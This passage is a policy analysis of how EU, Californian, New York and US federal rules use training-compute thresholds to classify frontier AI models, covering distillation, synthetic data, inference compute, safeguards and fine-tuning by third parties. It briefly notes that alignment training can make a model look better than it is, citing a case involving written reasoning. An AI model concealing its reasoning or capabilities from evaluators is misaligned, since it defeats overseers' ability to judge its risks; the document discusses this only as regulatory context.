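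Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar methods let a developer match a model's capabilities with up to ten times less compute. That seems high for distillation. Several of their examples show only that a student can be much smaller than its teacher, not that it performs as well. In the one experiment where they compare training compute at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less, a 2.5-fold reduction. Even that reduction would take some models below the threshold.

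The Commission doesn't explain why it excludes the parent's training. Erben and colleagues offer a reason that applies to models that generate training data. They say nobody can reliably work out how much of such a model's training compute contributes to the quality of the data. For instance, 17 models, many with undisclosed compute, helped produce the public dataset UltraFeedback.

The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines more strictly, saying that the compute count for a distilled or quantised version must include the compute used for the original model. That is right for quantised models, which keep the original weights in compressed form, but it contradicts the annex for distilled models.

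A company that owns both the parent and student models may still be unable to use the gap. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques a provider may use to develop a "model", and treats the provider's later work as part of the same model's lifecycle. The student could then share its parent's classification, regardless of its own compute. But the exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", and it isn't clear how to reconcile the two passages. A company that trained its own parent model with more than 10^25 FLOP would be wise to ask the AI Office before relying on the exclusion.

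This uncertainty also affects what Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" parent, a model that a company trains above the threshold, never releases and uses only to produce student models for sale. They note that the tactic's success would depend on whether regulators check for unreleased models.

If the parent model belongs to someone else, the main safeguard is the European Commission's power to designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this power covers models below the compute threshold. However, the duties then start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, so a company can still gain time by staying below the threshold.

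New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law similar to SB 53, briefly took a more direct approach. Its original version covered any model made from a frontier model through "knowledge distillation" if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The act defined knowledge distillation as a supervised technique that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. A smaller model could therefore fall under the law because of the size of the model it was distilled from.

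The $5 million minimum cost would have excluded many student models. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so $5 million would buy roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP. In the example above, generating the parent's answers and training the student on them takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost less than $600,000 at that price.

The distillation clause never took effect. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed the clause and brought the definition of a frontier model closer to California's. A model distilled from a frontier model now counts as one itself only if it exceeds 10^26 operations under New York's counting rules.

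### Publishing synthetic data

The Commission excludes compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because a provider may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text. This makes sense for a company that collects web pages, some of them written by a chatbot, but much less sense for one that generated the data itself and knows exactly how much compute it used.

Suppose the developer of the example model uses 10^24 FLOP to generate 5 trillion tokens of worked solutions with a copy of the model, then fine-tunes the model on the best tenth. If it keeps the solutions private, its total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. If it publishes them first, it can argue that the total is only 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The annex doesn't specify whether the developer would also have to publish the 4.5 trillion tokens it discarded.

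The tactic is harder to use in reinforcement learning, where the model generates new attempts after each round of updates. The inclusion rule applies to a model trained on data that "is not publicly accessible", so publishing the attempts after the run would probably be too late, and the developer would have to release them continuously during training. With either method, the developer would also give competitors material for distilling its model, which may hurt it more than the duties it hopes to avoid.

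A regulator could also challenge the tactic. Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation without an exception for public data, and the guidelines don't bind the courts. The Commission could designate the model anyway. It also says its list of exclusions may change, and it could close the gap by limiting the exclusion to data the provider did not generate or commission.

Erben and colleagues would have left out the compute used to generate any reusable synthetic data, public or private. They didn't want to treat companies that generate data differently from those that buy it, though they acknowledged that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission's compromise follows the recital for private data but exempts public data, which gives companies a reason to publish.

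### Moving effort from training to use

A model can also perform better by using more compute when it answers, for example by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best. None of the texts counts this compute once the model is in service. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can make up for using about 100 times less in training. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times more per answer can make up for using 1,000 to 10,000 times less in training.

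These are rough estimates that hold only within certain limits, and the experiments behind them weren't designed to measure this trade-off. Cost is also an obstacle. A 1,000-token answer from the example model takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. At 1,000 times that compute per answer, a billion answers would take 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 22 times the model's pre-training compute. This would be expensive for a company running a mass-market chatbot, but affordable for someone with only a few hundred difficult questions, such as an attacker looking for flaws in a piece of software.

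Recital 111 refers to activities before deployment, which supports leaving this computation out. Erben and colleagues add that companies further down the supply chain would apply these techniques, while the threshold targets model developers. Their argument is less convincing when the developer also runs the service and decides how long the model reasons.

The gap is smaller than it first appears because developers usually train a model to use long reasoning well. That training is mostly reinforcement learning, and its compute counts toward the EU threshold, including the compute used to generate the model's attempts. Sampling many answers from an existing model needs no such training, so the Commission would have to use its power to designate the model. A provider that plans to sell the example model with hundreds of attempts per answer should test it in that mode before concluding that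 it is less capable than the most advanced models.

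## Deciding whether a model belongs to the most regulated class

The AI Act and SB 53 both use a compute threshold to identify models whose developers have the heaviest duties. The EU's threshold is ten times lower than SB 53's, and exceeding it only creates a presumption that a model belongs in this group. The current federal order instead relies on a classified test of hacking ability.

| Text and class | What puts a model in the class | Who decides | Way out | Main effect |
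|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | The provider calculates; the Commission can overrule it | Rebuttal, or reassessment after a designation | Binding duties to test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it from theft |
| SB 53: frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | The developer calculates | None | Binding duties to publish and report |
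| Executive Order 14110: models subject to reporting (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer calculated | None, though the Department of Commerce could change the conditions | Reports to the government on training, security and test results |
| Executive Order 14409: covered frontier model | A score on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Unknown | Voluntary early access for the government |

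Of these texts, only Executive Order 14110 set a lower compute threshold for biological models. That threshold would have covered the largest ESM3 protein model, trained with about 10^24 FLOP, but the Commission's language requirement appears to exclude it.

### The EU presumption at 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because the test is relative, an unchanged model that met it in 2024 may not meet it now that newer models are better.

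The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before a large training run begins, so the deadline can pass long before the model exists. The reinforcement learning run brings the example model's total to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer had planned that run from the start, it would have had to notify the Commission during pre-training at the latest.

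With its notification, the provider can try to rebut the presumption. It has to show that the model "exceptionally" doesn't present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission looks mainly at capabilities, so useful evidence includes benchmark results that place the model well behind the leading models. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments.

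The model merged from two separately trained ones is a good candidate for rebuttal because its total of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP may overstate its abilities. The example model at 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP is a harder case. It probably trails the best models of late 2026 by a wide margin, but so does almost every model just above the threshold, which makes this gap hardly exceptional. The Act instead addresses that problem through Article 51(3), which lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

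The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the size of the training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, so wide use can count towards designating even a fairly modest model. From six months after the designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

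The AI Act also excuses providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless their models have systemic risk.

### California's line at 10^26 operations

Under SB 53, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model, and its developer can't rebut that classification by showing that the model performs poorly. Regulators also can't designate a model below the 10^26 threshold as a frontier model, so one trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is excluded even if it leads every benchmark.

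California's legislators chose to make the compute threshold hard to change. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments expressly excluded foundation models below the threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The California Department of Technology instead makes annual recommendations to the Legislature, which can change the threshold only by passing a new statute.

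The law then defines two groups of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun training one, and the definition in Counsel Stack includes compute the developer "intends to use". A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a large training run. The definition doesn't say when the status ends, so a company that trained one such model seems to keep it even if all its later models are smaller. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

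Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. It must also report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Only large developers face civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

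New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, and Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The classified federal benchmark

Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute figure. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

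This test is closer than a compute threshold to the danger that worries officials, because it depends on how well a model can break into computers, regardless of its size. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would stay outside the class if it were bad at hacking. A developer also can't determine on its own whether its model qualifies and has to ask the government, which the framework is supposed to let it do during development.

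Designation has modest formal consequences. Under the White House order, a developer would be able to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Public release may come later still.

A developer that stays out faces no penalty. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that it may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. They advise developers to plan for the 30 days and to obtain the security clearances they would need to discuss the benchmark.

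The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the resulting framework was finished, but withheld the document, the testing metrics and the starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Officials also declined to say who had seen it, Constantin (2026) reported the same day in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

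By early September the secrecy had led the non-profit group Protect Democracy to sue federal agencies for the records (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government responded with 132 pages but had blacked out nearly all of their content. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein.

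Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large developers had read the federal rules, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This puts the developer of the example model at a disadvantage. It can calculate its position under the AI Act and SB 53 in an afternoon, but it can't estimate how close it is to the federal threshold. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has called for the government to publish the rules.

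There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to fail them. It is much harder to justify withholding the procedural rules, such as who may ask for an assessment and how a developer can dispute the result.

### Safeguards don't lower a model's class

Even if the developer trains the example model until it refuses every dangerous request anyone has tried, the model's class doesn't change under the AI Act, SB 53 or the revoked order.

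Executive Order 14110 was the most explicit that safeguards do not take a model out of the regulated class. Its definition covered dual-use foundation models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against the dangerous uses. The Commission's guidelines have a similar effect, because they do not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for rebutting the presumption of systemic risk. SB 53 has a similar effect without a special rule, since its definition of a frontier model has no element that safeguards could affect.

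Alignment work therefore has no legal effect at this step, except that safety training counts against the developer by adding to the compute total. If the developer of the example model used 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP solely to teach it to be honest and to refuse dangerous requests, the total would rise to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. This would put the model into the systemic-risk class, and the developer couldn't use the safety training as grounds for removing it.

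The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and a model that refuses to use a capability still has it. A provider could still argue, against the Commission, that a trained refusal is one of the model's "specific characteristics" under Article 52(2), because it is stored in the weights. But that reading would make the law circular. Article 55 requires providers of models in the most regulated class to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If mitigation removed a model from the class, its provider would no longer have to test whether the mitigation was effective or report when it failed.

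The rule also has practical justifications. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights can train away the refusals and run the model without its filters. Alignment training can also make a model look better than it is, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed. A regulator would have to judge this potentially misleading evidence before it had the power to demand more.

The main objection to ignoring safeguards is that it gives developers less incentive to build them. Two companies with equally capable models have the same duties, even if one has invested a lot in safety and the other nothing. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the danger depends heavily on its filters and refusals, and a rule that ignores them treats a well-guarded service like a set of published weights. Some safeguards are also hard to remove, as the experiments with filtered training data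 showed.

This objection mostly stops applying once a model has been classified. Good safeguards make the duties in Article 55 easier to meet, and signatories of the Code of Practice consider them when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Because classification only determines whether anyone checks the safeguards, it is better to reward safety work by reducing what a developer must do.

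Durable measures such as data filtering need separate treatment because they can leave a model unable to do something, rather than trained to refuse. A provider could present the missing ability as evidence about capabilities, which the Commission considers. The provider would need to show that the ability is absent and that further training doesn't quickly restore it. A model trained without data on pathogens could still stay in the class if it matched the most advanced models at everything else.

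It is unclear whether the federal benchmark tests models with their safeguards in place. If officials test a model with its refusals intact, a developer could lower the score by training the model to decline hacking tasks. If they test a version without refusals, alignment work would have no effect on classification, as is the case in the EU. The order refers to "capabilities", which suggests the second approach, but outsiders can't confirm this while the framework is secret.

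### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Developers usually keep their compute figures secret, so outsiders have had to guess how many of the leading models exceed these thresholds. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high.

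*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that the figure includes post-training. This matters because SB 53 counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold. If the figure covered only pre-training, a model below the threshold at that stage could have been above it on release.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov had also estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, but he now considers about a quarter of that plausible. These are guesses, but the size of the correction indicates how far off a careful outsider's estimate can be.

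#### The consequences under SB 53

A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model, however capable it is, so its developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report when releasing it. An accident involving the model isn't a critical safety incident either, because all four kinds in the statute involve a frontier model.

This gap seems to have mattered already. McCandlish cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which fell outside the rules because of the compute threshold, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

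A developer's duties under SB 53 depend on whether it has trained, or begun to train, any model above the threshold. If Anthropic has, it is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. It must then publish a framework that addresses catastrophic risk, which the act defines by reference to frontier models. A company could therefore comply fully while leaving its smaller models out of the framework, even if one of them was its most capable. A company that had trained only models below the threshold wouldn't be a frontier developer and would have no duties under the act.

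Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and publishes safety reports on models whether or not they exceed the threshold, so the gap may have little effect on its practice. A company that would prefer to publish less benefits more from the gap.

#### The consequences under the AI Act

The AI Act's presumption applies above a training compute threshold that is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so it covers many models that SB 53's threshold excludes. For example, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP is below California's threshold but has used six times the EU's.

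| Model | Training compute | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model after pre-training | 9 × 10^24 | No presumption | Not a frontier model |
| Example model with the reinforcement learning run | 1.03 × 10^25 | Presumed to have systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| A leading model trained efficiently | 6 × 10^25 | Presumed to have systemic risk; little hope of rebuttal | Not a frontier model |
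| A leading model trained on a larger scale | 3 × 10^26 | Presumed to have systemic risk; little hope of rebuttal | Frontier model |

Anthropic hasn't published a FLOP figure for each model, so not every Claude model can be placed in this table. At least some seem to belong in the third row. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that rules for large developers start at 10^25 FLOP, and that it expects this to bring more of its own models into scope. That could happen only if some of the models now out of scope used at least 10^25 FLOP.

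If a developer built a leading model with less than 10^25 FLOP, the model could still fall into the Act's most regulated class. It would have high-impact capabilities by definition, since it would match the most advanced models, and passing the compute threshold only creates a presumption of those capabilities. The Commission would probably have to designate the model, so the developer might gain some time but couldn't count on avoiding the classification.

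#### The argument over a lower line

On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposed Anthropic's proposal to move the US threshold to 10^25 FLOP, saying it could impose costs on smaller developers and so favour the richest companies. He said this was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

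Kaplan's statement four days later undermines the comparison. If some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26, then 10^25 is less than a factor of ten below them. Sacks may still be right about the largest models at other companies, most of which don't publish figures. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data either.

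A revenue test can address the fair concern about small developers. SB 53 already reserves its most demanding duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic's recommendation concerns large developers. A university or start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could stay exempt under a lower compute threshold if the legislature applied a revenue test to all the duties.

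### Efficiency gains and a fixed threshold

Kaplan attributes the recent growth in capabilities mainly to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same compute. Each year, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, so a model covered by a fixed compute threshold can have an equally capable successor that falls below it.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by a team led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, analysed more than 200 results from language models between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (a gain of 2.8 times a year), with a plausible range of five to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and other colleagues, combines scores from many benchmarks and puts the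 gain at about six times a year.

The table shows what these rates would do to an ability that requires 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (slow end of the 2024 range) | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 47 months |
| 2.8 times | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |

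Governor Newsom signed SB 53 about 14 months before Kaplan's disclosure. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that required just over 10^26 operations at signing would have required about 1.2 × 10^25 by the time of the disclosure. If it falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, the figure would be about 3 × 10^25. On either estimate, a developer could have matched the abilities California's law was aimed at while staying well below its threshold. This fits what Anthropic reported, although one company's models aren't enough to confirm a particular rate.

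Progress may have sped up since those studies. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from OpenAI's codebase. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. More compute also lowers loss, so better methods may not explain all of the change, and a result on one company's code may not hold for other text.

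A single yearly rate can also mislead because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). A technique might save almost no compute at 10^20 FLOP but cut the compute needed by a factor of four at 10^25 FLOP. A rate measured on the largest models may therefore exaggerate how quickly a developer with a small budget could reach the same abilities.

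A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as training grows more efficient and as developers get more and faster chips each year. Training runs above 10^25 FLOP become common, so the AI Act's presumption covers a growing number of models that are far from the frontier. Meanwhile, an unusually efficient developer may approach the frontier with less compute and fall outside the presumption. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the weaker models, but it would also exclude more of the efficiently trained models near the frontier.

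Which error matters more depends on the purpose of the class. The AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones, so a model that only matches the best of 2024 doesn't need to be in the class. But a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen remains just as dangerous when better models exist. For dangers like this, the falling cost of training a model with a given ability is the more serious problem.

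By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must send the Legislature its first recommendations on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and the two kinds of developer. The department must try to keep these definitions applied to the frontier of AI development. The criteria in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* include whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

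A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because an outsider can't check a number that the developer keeps secret. The corrected estimates for Claude illustrate this problem. The department's form for public comments closed on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure, but the department can still take the disclosure into account because the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

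California may also make the compute threshold less important. A November 2026 report for the governor recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage of a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the Legislature adopted those standards without a compute threshold, a developer could not avoid them by training its models more efficiently.

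## Deciding whether a change creates a new model and a new responsible developer

A company that further trains someone else's model has to work out whether it takes on the duties that apply to that class of model. The EU decides this mainly by comparing two amounts of compute. California's SB 53 has no separate rule for companies that modify a model, and its definition of a developer can be read in two ways.

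### The one-third rule

Under recital 97 of the AI Act, developers may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". The Act doesn't specify when this happens or who then becomes the provider, so the European Commission addressed both questions in its guidelines. It drew on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. By analogy, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

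A significant change is hard to measure, so the Commission added an indicative criterion. A modifier meets it by using more than a third of the original model's training compute. With its reinforcement learning run, the example model has a total of 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, and a third of that is 3.4 × 10^24. In tokens of full fine-tuning, this is

3.4 × 10^24 / (6 × 10^11) = 5.7 × 10^12,

or 5.7 trillion. A hospital group that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of medical records uses about 1/5,700 of that amount.

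Reinforcement learning reaches the threshold with fewer training tokens because, for a model with systemic risk, the Commission's cumulative measure of compute includes generating the model's attempts. A modifier that had the example model generate 10 trillion tokens and then trained it on a quarter of them would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP for generation and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for training. The total, 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, is just over the one-third threshold.

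The Commission expects a modification this large to change the model noticeably and to use enough new data to matter for copyright. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission also thinks its provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen the effect of such a change in its own risk assessment. Few modifications were that large in July 2025, and the Commission calls the criterion mainly forward-looking.

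The threshold is relative so that large and small models get equal treatment. Training on a given amount of text takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many parameters, so the threshold should rise with the number of parameters. But it also rises with the amount of original training data. If the developer had pre-trained the example model on 45 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, a modifier could add about three times as much text before becoming a provider. This could be justified, since a model trained for longer may take more data to change, but the Commission doesn't give a reason.

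The European Commission's FAQ describes the one-third rule as if it were the whole test, and says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Under the guidelines, however, the test is whether the change is significant, and the one-third fraction is only an indicator. A modifier well below a third can expect not to be treated as a provider in most cases. But a change that used little compute and made a model much more dangerous would meet the general test despite falling below the threshold, and the guidelines don't explain which prevails.

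### When nobody has published the original compute

If a modifier can't be expected to know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed amount, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

| Original model | A third of its actual compute | Substitute if the compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|
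| Example model after pre-training, 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Example model with reinforcement learning, 1.03 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| A leading model, 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The substitute makes little difference for a model just above 10^25 FLOP, but it is much stricter for most others. Someone who modifies the example model after pre-training could use 5 trillion tokens if the original compute is known, but only 56 billion if it isn't. Modifiers therefore benefit from asking the original provider for the compute figure or estimating it. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can count the parameters, so the only missing figure is usually the number of training tokens.

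### What a new provider has to do

Recital 109 limits the duties of a modifier that becomes a provider. The modifier's technical documentation only has to describe the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data only have to cover the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. A modifier that releases its version under a free and open-source licence can avoid the documentation and representative requirements, unless the model has systemic risk.

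These duties apply only to a company that places the modified model on the EU market, which can include using it internally. The Commission counts internal use if the model is used in processes that are essential for providing a service to others or that affect people's rights. A hospital group that heavily modified a model and used it only to plan its patients' treatment could therefore be a provider.

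If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier has much heavier duties. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding the one-third compute threshold, or of learning that it will, and must assess and reduce systemic risks under Article 55.

It is less clear whether recital 109 limits that risk assessment to the modification. Orrick's summary says a modifier's obligations are limited to the modification and mentions no exception. But the Commission explains the limit only for documentation, copyright and the data summary. A modifier should plan to assess the whole model, because it can't judge how dangerous a change is without testing the modified model.

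### The original provider's own changes

The one-third rule applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. Under the European Commission's lifecycle rule, anything the original provider does to a model after starting pre-training, or has someone else do on its behalf, counts as development of the same model. This holds regardless of how much compute the provider adds or whether the model is already on the market.

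The same training run can therefore have different legal consequences. Suppose someone adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training to the example model, which was trained with 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Who does the training | New model? | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|
| The original provider | No | The original provider |
| A contractor working for the original provider | No | The original provider |
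| An independent company that then sells its version in the EU | Yes | That company, while the original provider still answers for the original |

Under the lifecycle rule, the original provider still has most of its obligations. It must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, assess that risk continuously. Its later training also counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

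A provider starts a new model by carrying out another large pre-training run, which the Commission describes as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities. This rule is awkward to apply when a provider continues pre-training its old weights on as much text as it used the first time. The second run looks foundational, but it is also later development of an existing model, which fits the rule's wording better.

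### How the rules changed after consultation

The Commission's first version, in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025), was considerably stricter.

| Question | Draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When does an outsider become a provider? | Above 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Above a third of the original model's compute |
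| When does an outsider become the provider of a model with systemic risk? | Above 3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the original has systemic risk | Above a third of the original model's compute, if the original has systemic risk |
| What if the original is below 10^25 FLOP and the change takes the total above it? | The outsider becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk, if it knows or should know the original compute | No specific rule for outsiders |
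| Must a modifier assess the systemic risk of the whole model? | Yes, anew | Not specified |
| Can the original provider's own changes create a new model? | Yes, if they are large enough | No |

Under the draft, a hospital group would have become a provider after fine-tuning the example model on about 5 billion tokens. Under the final guidelines, it can use a thousand times as many without becoming a provider, if it starts from the version that has only been pre-trained. The draft threshold would have affected companies that were only adapting a model to their field, few of which would have thought of themselves as model developers.

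The draft set the threshold for modifiers at a third of the general thresholds of 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP, while the final text sets it at a third of the compute used for the particular model being modified. Orrick describes the threshold as unchanged, but only the fraction is the same.

The AI Office said it meant its draft threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for later years. It assumed that, as of April 2025, no downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk and few if any reached the threshold. The final guidelines keep the forward-looking purpose but leave out the assumption.

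### Two abandoned American rules

SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, used a fixed amount of compute to decide when fine-tuning created a new model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June 2024 version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created another covered model and become its developer. The bill later added a minimum of $10 million in fine-tuning compute, according to *Guide to SB 1047* by the blogger thezvi.

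Below that amount, the original developer stayed responsible. The bill called the altered version a "covered model derivative", a term that also included unmodified copies, copies with added tools, and copies with safeguards removed. Before training, the original developer needed a safety protocol giving reasonable assurance that neither the model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 thus made a company responsible for nearly every altered version of a covered model, but this meant developers had to answer for changes made by strangers. The duty to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled.

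The other rule was a federal export control on the weights of advanced models, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025. It would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations, counting any fine-tuning, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). A company that built a closed model on someone else's published weights would have been exempt if its additional training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. In May 2025 the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

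The export rule determined who needed a licence, not who counted as a developer, but it raised the same question of how much further training should matter. The table applies each approach to a company that downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, trains it further and sells the result as a closed model.

| Further training | EU guidelines | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Export rule (withdrawn) | SB 53 |
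|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | No new provider | Original developer responsible | Exempt | Depends on the reading |
| 3 × 10^25 | No new provider | New developer | Exemption lost | Depends on the reading |
| 7 × 10^25 | New provider | New developer | Exemption lost | Depends on the reading |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | New provider | New developer | Exemption lost | Frontier developer |

### SB 53's two readings

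The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets no percentage or fixed amount for fine-tuning. Its threshold for frontier models is cumulative, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes, but its definition of a frontier developer covers a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing power.

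Suppose a hospital group with $2 billion in annual revenue downloads the open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it on medical records with 10^21 operations. The result is a frontier model because the total is above 10^26. Whether the hospital group is a frontier developer depends on whether the original developer's operations count toward the group's total.

One reading counts the compute from the original training run as well as the fine-tuning, because the developer definition refers back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the original run. The hospital group would then be a frontier developer, and its revenue would make it a large one, subject to all the law's duties and penalties. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, writes that the statute seems to require this cumulative approach.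 His example is Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and might technically qualify if it fine-tuned one for customer service. Alibaba didn't disclose the compute used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor the state could easily check whether Airbnb qualified.

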